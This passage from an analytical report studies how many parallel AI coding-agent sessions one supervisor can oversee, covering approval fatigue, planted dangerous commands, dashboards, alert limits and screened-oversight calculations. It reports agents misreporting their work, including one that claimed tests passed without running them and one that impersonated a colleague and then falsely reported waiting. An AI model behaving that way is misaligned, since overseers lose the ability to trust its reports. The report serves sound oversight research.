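| Only during a 40-hour week | Half | 3 |
| Only during a 60-hour week | Half | 2 |
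| Evenly through day and night | None | 1.4 |

All four rows are consistent with Anthropic's ratio. That ratio is an average over people who use agents constantly and people who barely use them. If waits shorter than 30 minutes count as work, the true figures are even lower.

More importantly, the ratio does not measure mistakes. Someone who started six agents and never looked at them again would count the same as someone who started six and checked every line.

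Wilmers and colleagues compared agents' code with code that the same person had written by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase, and found no difference in how often people later deleted or reverted the two. This rate is better evidence of quality than a count of changes, since people tend to remove code that turns out to be bad.

However, they can only remove a fault after somebody finds it. The comparison is also between two ways of writing code, not between people running few sessions and people running many. If running a dozen agents made engineers careless, the code they wrote by hand might get worse too, and the two rates would still match.

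The share of employees' sessions spent managing agents, which Anthropic calls "meta-work", also rose from 10% to 22%. It was highest among infrastructure staff, at 29% (Hochstein, 2026, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*). Some employees had one agent review another's output. One had an agent sort other agents' requests, a small-scale form of screened oversight.

The 22% is a share of chats, not of working time. An automatic classifier used one-line summaries of 2,000 sampled chats to identify those about tasks such as writing instructions for agents, reviewing plans for them or building dashboards. The figure would not include the time an engineer spends answering questions in an ordinary coding session, so supervision as a whole could take up far more of the week. However, it does include documenting how to work with agents, which isn't oversight.

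### More text than anyone can read

Anthropic also estimated how long employees would need just to read what their agents wrote in a week. The estimate treats each token as 0.75 words and assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results for four groups of departments:

| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
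| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who read for all 168 hours of a week would get through about 40% of the material, and one who read for a normal working week would get through 9%.

Two agents writing without a break could produce this much text in a 40-hour week. At 250 words a minute, 424 hours of reading is about 6.4 million words, or 8.5 million tokens. Coding agents write 34 to 47 tokens a second, so one agent would need 50 to 69 hours.

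Engineers don't need to read everything, since much of the output is presumably commands, progress notes and drafts that the agent later replaced. But 250 words a minute is a reading speed for ordinary prose, and people read code more slowly. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that a person concentrating on code reads 20 to 40 lines a minute, while agents write 140 to 200.

Anthropic's customers have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and in each turn the agent took around ten actions and wrote an average of 2,400 words.

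Reading 2,400 words takes 9.6 minutes. The 3-minute interaction in the queueing example is therefore long enough to read less than a third of an average turn, with no time left to think about it or reply. If the supervisor read everything, and the agent still ran for 12 minutes at a time, the ceiling would fall to about two sessions:

- fan-out = 12 ÷ 9.6 + 1 = 2.25

People who knew the subject well had even more to read. Each prompt in an expert's session led to about 3,200 words of output, which takes 13 minutes to read, compared with 600 words and 2 minutes in a novice's. A skilled supervisor's agents can do more between visits, which raises the neglect time but also gives the supervisor more to read.

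Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of the experts' sessions still ended in a verifiable success, such as passing tests, compared with 4% of the novices'. Claude rated users' expertise from the transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. Users may therefore have looked more expert when a session was going well, so the true benefit of expertise could be smaller.

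In the same study, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A billing function that ignores refunds is usually a mistake in how the work was done, where supervisors made few of the decisions.

### Approving requests out of habit

Many people seem to stop reading permission requests, even though a request is often a single command that takes seconds to read. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described the same approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues warn about.

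Careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If 99 commands in 100 are harmless, someone who reads every one closely should approve 99% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they are willing to refuse when a decision seems to matter, although they may reject a plan only because they wanted something different.

Oversight is easier to measure when the faults are planted. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The command was refused by 143 testers (13.6%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

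Anthropic published this test to justify replacing manual approval with its own software, and the test conditions may have made people look worse than they are. The testers had little to lose in a practice environment, and a developer whose own database is at stake might read more carefully. The fall from 17% to 5% may also have causes other than fatigue, since testers who completed 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. Still, the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

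The software blocked 89% of the same commands. Of the 116 it let through, the testers refused six. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's. The testers apparently tended to miss the same commands as the software, so having both check every command would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who read each command carefully could add much more. In the earlier article, Anthropic warned that someone who checks each action may be worse off leaving the job to the software.

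A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude to stop requesting approval for shell commands. With fewer requests, each agent runs longer before a person has to respond, so the calculated fan-out rises, but the supervisor's chance of catching a dangerous command falls to zero.

Running more sessions could bring on approval fatigue sooner. If each session makes ten requests an hour, a supervisor reaches 50 requests in five hours with one session and in one hour with five. The test did not vary the number of sessions, so it is unclear whether people would tire after the same number of requests if those requests came from different tasks.

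Finished work isn't necessarily safer, since Long and colleagues cite research in which most developers failed to notice harmful changes an agent had made.

### How the predictions compare

Experienced developers usually choose to run three sessions, which is also the ceiling from the corrected fan-out formula. This match is only weak support for the formula, because its 12-minute runs and 3-minute interactions were illustrative and the developers had other reasons to stop at three, such as having few tasks that would not interfere with one another. Their numbers are also close to the four objects that people can track in the laboratory, but developers who rarely watch their agents aren't testing that limit.

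In the queueing model's example, three sessions are stopped 27% of the time, but Anthropic found that its agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for a person. This difference seems at first to contradict the model.

In the model, sessions can be stopped 80% of the time whether a supervisor has 20 open or only one, so we can't infer from the waiting time how many sessions people had open. With 20 sessions like those in the example, the supervisor could keep only four running, and the other 16 would be waiting or getting attention. A single session would also be stopped 80% of the time if the agent worked for 45 seconds at a time, the median for Claude Code, and each reply took 3 minutes.

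Agents that need an answer also have to wait while employees are in meetings, and the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, according to *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Nights could add even more waiting, since a session left open at six in the evening has waited 15 hours by nine the next morning. Much of the 80% could therefore be time when employees were asleep, unless Anthropic excluded waits of more than 30 minutes here too.

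Hochstein points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent does little harm compared with a serious fault that nobody catches. A supervisor who reads everything properly will leave agents waiting, so a high waiting share could be a good sign.

Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiments suggest that much of the delay would come from supervisors not noticing that a session needs help. Developers interviewed by Long and colleagues described this kind of delay, in which they came back to a window and found an agent stuck on a question. But the interviews don't show how long those waits lasted, so we can't tell whether they added up to more time than sessions spent in the queue, as they did in the drone experiments.

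Developers also forgot what they had told one session while working on another, and half of them kept logs to compensate. This seems consistent with the interruption experiments, and it supports a fan-out formula in which interaction time rises with the number of sessions. However, none of these studies timed the same person with two sessions and then with six.

The findings agree most clearly with the model on long runs. The model predicted that letting agents work for longer would raise the ceiling only slightly, because the supervisor would have more to check at the end. Review was the bottleneck for Duthu, the developers studied by Dhanorkar and colleagues discussed it more than any other form of oversight, and Anthropic's engineers have about ten times as much to read as they can fit into a working week.

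Answering the most urgent request first can shorten dangerous delays, but the supervisor has to know which request is urgent, and in practice that can be hard to tell. An Anthropic engineer quoted by Hochstein compared agents to children who sound as alarmed when they need help opening a juice box as when they have a bleeding finger. If every request looks equally urgent, the supervisor has to open each one to find out, and that takes up some of the time that prioritizing was supposed to save.

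Laboratory studies correctly predicted that people would miss rare faults, but underestimated how many. When 1% of pictures contained a target, people missed 30% of the targets, whereas Anthropic's testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands. People in the laboratory studies knew they were looking for something, but the testers were trying to get a coding task done and nobody had told them to look out for dangerous commands. Supervisors are usually in the testers' position, so laboratory miss rates are probably too low for permission requests.

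The closest figure for review of finished work comes from the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where participants checked one task at a time and left 61% of silent defects unfixed. Neither rate shows how much worse people get when they oversee several sessions.

None of the studies described here gave people different numbers of agent sessions and counted the faults they caught. The interviews show how many sessions people choose to run, and Anthropic's workforce data show how long the agents worked. Answering the question would take a fairly large experiment. Researchers would need roughly 350 planted faults in each condition to distinguish reliably between a detection rate of 70% with two sessions and 60% with six. With ten faults per person, that means at least 70 participants, and somewhat more because some people are better at finding faults. Anthropic's test of permission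 requests had 15 times as many participants.

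## Interface designs tested for reducing a supervisor's load

Better software can help one supervisor keep more sessions going by making it easier to divide up work, notice which session needs attention, recall what that session was doing and check the result. Few experiments have tested whether the supervisor also catches more faults.

### A plan, a log and a dashboard

After interviewing developers, Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot, which combines three aids for people running several coding sessions. Its planning view shows which tasks depend on each other or would change the same file. It then proposes an order and a session for each task, and the developer can change both. A session log keeps a full record of each agent's work and two shorter versions, one covering changes and decisions and the other only progress. The dashboard has a card for each task, which is blue while the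 agent works and green once the agent reports that it has finished. If the agent needs help, the card blinks yellow and shows the agent's question.

Sixteen developers each spent up to 20 minutes on one small app with ParallelPilot and up to 20 minutes on another without it. Half started with the tool. Each app had six tasks: two that changed the same file, two that built on each other and two that were independent. Developers working without ParallelPilot could still open several Copilot sessions, ask for a plan and take notes.

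| Average per participant | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most sessions used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Sessions they would feel comfortable supervising | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
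| Feeling of control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The last two differences were not statistically significant, but the others were. Participants completed 63% more tasks per minute with ParallelPilot, while their peak number of sessions rose by 41%, so running more agents probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Long and colleagues tested the three parts together, so it is unclear which helped. Participants watched a short video on supervising parallel agents before using the tool. Six of the eight who started with ParallelPilot said they later used what they had learned when working without it, so some of the benefit may come from better habits.

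Fifteen of the 16 participants were fairly new to running agents in parallel. With ParallelPilot, they peaked at about three concurrent sessions, the number that the experienced developers in the interviews usually chose. The tool may therefore help beginners catch up without raising the limit for experts. However, the study could not have detected a much higher limit, because two of the six tasks had to wait for others to finish and at most four could sensibly run at once.

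The experiment did not measure how well participants detected errors. They did not have to review or merge code, and the researchers checked only that the tasks participants reported as complete matched real changes in the code. On the dashboard, the session from the earlier example that wrote worthless tests would have a blue card and then a green one, just like a session that was going well. When asked which way of working made agents' output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

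Some participants felt the tool distanced them from the code. One became less likely to ask agents follow-up questions and "deeply inspect" their work. Two others said having to work out for themselves what each session was doing had helped them remember it. Twenty minutes is also too short to show how much people forget over a working day. Participants felt comfortable supervising an average of four sessions, but they might not be able to check that many reliably.

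### Change logs and summaries

A supervisor who returns to a session has to work out what has changed. *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) compared several ways to speed this up. Thirty-five people watched about 50 aircraft on a simulated naval display and reported important changes, such as an unknown aircraft coming within 50 miles of their ship. Five times in each 15-minute run, the display went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving.

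One group saw only the current situation. A second could replay the missed period at 20 times normal speed, and a third had the same replay with markers on the aircraft that had changed. A fourth had the markers without the replay. The fifth had a table listing each change, its time and the aircraft involved.

People with the table reported changes 57% faster than people with no aid, and missed none. Plain replay was worse than no aid. After a blank period, people with replay took 32 seconds to report each change, compared with 23 for people with no aid, and they reported only about half of the changes. They still used it about 30 times in every run. People with markers alone missed few changes but made the most errors, because they could see which aircraft had changed but often had to guess how.

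St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, note that interruptions disrupt situation awareness in many jobs, from running industrial plants to fighting wildfires. A list of changes since the last visit would probably help a supervisor returning to an agent session more than scrolling back through the record. A coloured dot that shows only that something has happened could lead to the same guessing as the markers.

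The table worked so well partly because the software recorded every important change correctly. Agents' summaries of their own work are much less complete. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the recorded actions in more than 5,000 coding sessions. On average, the report mentioned about one action in eleven. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims.

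A short report must leave out most actions, so omissions alone don't indicate a problem. Reports were almost as complete when developers later had to change the agent's code as when they didn't, so a supervisor can't use a thin report as a warning. The further agents strayed from their plans, the more closely their reports resembled the plan instead of the work. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had not run any.

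A safer log would use the recorded commands, much as the naval table used the aircraft's movements. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claimed result that no recorded action has verified. A supervisor could then see when an agent had not run its tests, but the marks would not catch worthless tests that the agent wrote and ran.

A more elaborate aid can speed up reviewing without making it more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to judge a web-browsing agent's answers. Participants always had the usual step-by-step record, and sometimes also had a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Identifying a wrong answer took them 230 seconds with the checklist and 271 without it.

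Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the checklist and 73% without it, but this small gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. When they accepted a wrong answer, they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside requirements contributed to this higher confidence, since the agent sometimes wrongly assessed a requirement as met. The experiment included so few wrong answers that it could have missed a moderate improvement in detecting them.

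### Queues and the sessions that never join them

A queue saves the supervisor from searching for the next session to deal with, and its order affects how long sessions wait. Suppose a 10-minute review, a 3-minute question and a 1-minute permission request are all waiting. If the supervisor handles them in that order, the average wait is 7.7 minutes. Taking the shortest first cuts it to 1.7 minutes, although the total work is still 14 minutes.

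*Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and Mehrotra, 2012) compared three ways of showing alarms to people supervising search robots. Some operators saw every current alarm and chose which to handle. Others saw one alarm at a time, either in order of arrival or with the shortest job first. The shortest-job-first group did about as well as the best group on every measure except missed victims, where the order-of-arrival group did best and the group that chose its own alarms did worst. Each of those two groups also came last on at least one measure.

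The queue's design therefore affected what people noticed as well as how quickly they worked. Perhaps choosing from a list takes attention away from searching. But if a supervisor of agents always takes the shortest job first, quick permission requests can keep delaying a long review, which may matter most. A maximum wait would prevent this.

A more serious problem is that some failing sessions never join the queue. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed agent runs, and an agent or a tool flagged a problem in only 31% of them. A queue based on those flags would have missed about two-thirds of the failures. An AI model classified the runs, so the exact share is uncertain.

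The paper also describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent never asked its supervisor for help. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

Software could add any session that had gone an hour without a visit to the queue, even if it had not requested attention. Checking 20 sessions for one minute each would take 20 minutes of every hour. The checks could be worthwhile because in 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, though the supervisor would have to find it within the minute.

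### Limits on alerts

Computer security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, according to figures from the security company Vectra AI cited in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026). The teams cannot deal with 67% of these alerts and report that 83% are false.

A limit on alerts would keep the workload manageable. If each alert takes 3 minutes and the supervisor should be busy no more than 70% of the time, the limit is 14 alerts an hour. With 20 sessions, each session could send one alert about every 86 minutes.

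Holding back alerts doesn't reduce the number of problems, however. If the sessions produce 30 alerts an hour, the software has to hold back 16, and the supervisor can't catch the problems those 16 would have flagged. It would be safer to turn off alerts only for sessions whose mistakes are easy to undo, much as Cleveland Clinic cut its monitoring of low-risk patients.

Conklin and colleagues propose, but have not tested, adjusting the limit to the supervisor's workload. In their submarine example, software would estimate how busy the crew is from factors such as depth, nearby vessels and recent manoeuvres. Because the crew may be busiest when an intrusion would do the most damage, the software would hold back only low-value alerts at busy times and would show more alerts whenever the submarine's communications exposed it to attack. It would also keep every hidden alert for later inspection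 and regularly make a person review a sample.

Supervisors of agents could have the same problem, since they are likely to be busiest when a shared fault makes many sessions fail at once. Grouping the resulting alerts by cause would reduce the load without hiding the fault.

### One instruction for several sessions

Supervisors can also save time by giving one instruction to a group, as the OFFSET commanders did with dozens of vehicles. People may be able to track groups much as they track single objects. Jiang and colleagues report that the usual tracking limit of three or four can apply to groups if, for example, the objects in each group move along a shared path, but the evidence is mixed.

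A mistake in a group instruction affects every session that receives it. Suppose a supervisor gets one instruction in 50 wrong. If the supervisor instructs 12 sessions separately, there is a 22% chance that at least one goes wrong, and usually only one does. Sending all 12 a single shared instruction lowers that chance to 2%, but any mistake then affects every session. The average number of faulty sessions is the same in both cases.

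The supervisor could spend some of the saved time testing the instruction on one session before sending it to the others. Some sessions could still misread a correct instruction. If the display shows only that the group is 90% finished, the supervisor cannot see which session is doing something different.

### Approving a plan before the agent starts

Changing a plan takes less effort than changing finished work. Suppose reading a plan takes 1 minute, and each misunderstanding that gets through adds a 3-minute review. Reading every plan then saves the supervisor time only if more than one in three needs correcting. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, so reading them might save about as much time as it takes. It could be worth much more if it prevented a fault the supervisor would miss later.

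Approving an agent's plan does little about mistakes the agent makes while carrying it out. Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, lets people edit its plan before it starts and asks for approval before irreversible actions. In their first study, 12 people used it for three tasks at once. Of the 31 attempts that did not run out of time or hit a technical problem, 16 ended in a wrong result. One task was to find all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and in most of the wrong attempts at that task, the agent did not scroll down to the appetizer section. The study had no comparison group without plan approval, so it can't show whether approval prevented other errors.

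Agents also depart from their plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned an average of 28% of their stated steps. Dropping a step can be reasonable, since the agent may have learned something that makes it pointless. Developers were no more likely to change an agent's code later if it had strayed further from its plan. But a supervisor's approval of the original plan doesn't cover whatever the agent did instead.

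People may also check the result less carefully after approving a sensible plan. In another study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying the agent's process was reasonable. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite research by He and colleagues, who found that involving people in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

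### Screened oversight, step by step

Suppose 20 sessions under screened oversight take 1,000 consequential actions a day, such as deleting files or sending payments, and 10 of these are harmful. The screening software flags 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The supervisor spends 3 minutes on each flag and recognises 70% of the harmful actions among them:

- harmful actions flagged = 10 × 0.9 = 9
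- harmless actions flagged = 990 × 0.05 = 49.5
- review time = 58.5 × 3 minutes = 2.9 hours
- harmful actions stopped = 9 × 0.7 = 6.3

The supervisor stops about six of the ten harmful actions. One gets past the software, and nearly three get past the supervisor even though the software has flagged them. Changing one figure at a time shows which matter most:

| Change | Flags a day | Review time | Harmful actions stopped, out of 10 |
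|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 2.9 hours | 6.3 |
| Software flags every harmful action | 59.5 | 3.0 hours | 7.0 |
| Supervisor recognises 90% instead of 70% | 58.5 | 2.9 hours | 8.1 |
| Software wrongly flags 1% instead of 5% | 18.9 | 0.9 hours | 6.3 |

The share of harmful actions stopped is the software's detection rate multiplied by the supervisor's, so the lower rate, here the supervisor's, limits it more. Perfect software would raise the total stopped only to 7, while a perfect supervisor would raise it to 9.

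The number of sessions one person can cover depends mainly on false flags, which take up 85% of review time. Someone who spends 70% of an eight-hour day (5.6 hours) on flags could cover 38 sessions if the software wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions, or 118 if it wrongly flags 1%.

The detection rate is 63% in both cases, but more sessions take more harmful actions. About four harmful actions a day go undetected with 20 sessions, seven with 38 and 22 with 118. An organisation that could tolerate no more than four a day would have to limit the supervisor to 21 sessions, even if the supervisor had time for more.

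Fewer false flags could also help the supervisor recognise the real ones. With the original figures, 15% of flags are real, and cutting the false-flag rate to 1% raises that share to 48%. People miss fewer targets when targets are common, though the laboratory evidence comes from simpler search tasks.

Supervisors may recognise far fewer than 70% of harmful actions, even when warned. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 56% of those explicitly warned still accepted malicious code. If the supervisor in the example recognised only 44% of flagged harmful actions, the number stopped would fall from 6.3 to 4.

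The calculation also assumes that the agent waits for a decision on each flagged action. If flags arrive at random over eight hours, the supervisor is busy 37% of the time, and a flag waits less than 2 minutes on average. Most agents can pause that long. If the agents carry on and the supervisor reads the flags at the end of the day, any harm may already have happened.

Random checks are a poor way to find harmful actions that the software misses. Each day it leaves about 941 actions unflagged, and one of them is harmful. A supervisor who spent an extra hour a day checking 20 of them at random would find a harmful one about once every 47 working days. Planting known harmful actions would measure how often the software misses them much faster, provided they resembled real ones.

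### Reviewing only some of the finished work

Software can also sort finished work, accepting some results automatically and sending the others to a person. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records. Each system stated how confident it was in its answer, and answers below a chosen confidence level went to a person. Overall reliability is then:

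- reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate when they worked alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to meet a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

Sonnet 5 needed less review than GPT-5.4 because its stated confidence better predicted whether its answers were correct. The published figures imply that about 84% of its automatically accepted answers were correct, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. If every review takes the same time, one person can cover about a third more cases with Sonnet 5.

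Comparisons at a single target can mislead, because some systems use only a few confidence levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated five different values, and none separated its right answers from its wrong ones well enough, so it could meet the target only if people reviewed everything. A system that reports the same confidence for most of its work does little to help a supervisor decide what to check.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people reviewing these answers would be right 90% of the time, but did not measure it. Under that assumption, no amount of review could raise reliability above 90%. If reviewers were right only 75% of the time, Sonnet 5 would still meet the 76% target at its current level of review, but GPT-5.4 would not. As in the example of screened oversight, reviewers' accuracy matters more when the software sends them more work.

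Many errors can remain in the work nobody reviews. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes a system that classified clinical notes correctly 71.5% of the time. A checking layer accepted 72.3% of its results, and 84.4% of those were correct. About 861 of the 1,425 errors went to review, and the other 564 were accepted. If reviewers corrected 70% of the errors they saw, which the paper assumes only for illustration, 58% of all the errors would remain.

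Software can also accept work because there is nothing in it to check. In *Interpreting Selective-Review Coverage for Head-and-Neck Auto-Contours*, Moon, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a radiotherapy-planning system in which one program outlines organs on a scan and a second decides which outlines a person should review. In 1,167 of 3,968 records, the outline was empty even though the organ was there. The second program accepted all of these, and they made up about 76% of the outlines it accepted. Allowing it to accept only non-empty outlines solved this problem without sending any more usable outlines to review.

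A similar rule could catch the worthless tests in the earlier example. Before accepting the session's work, software could deliberately break the code and run the tests again. If they still passed, it would flag the session for the supervisor.
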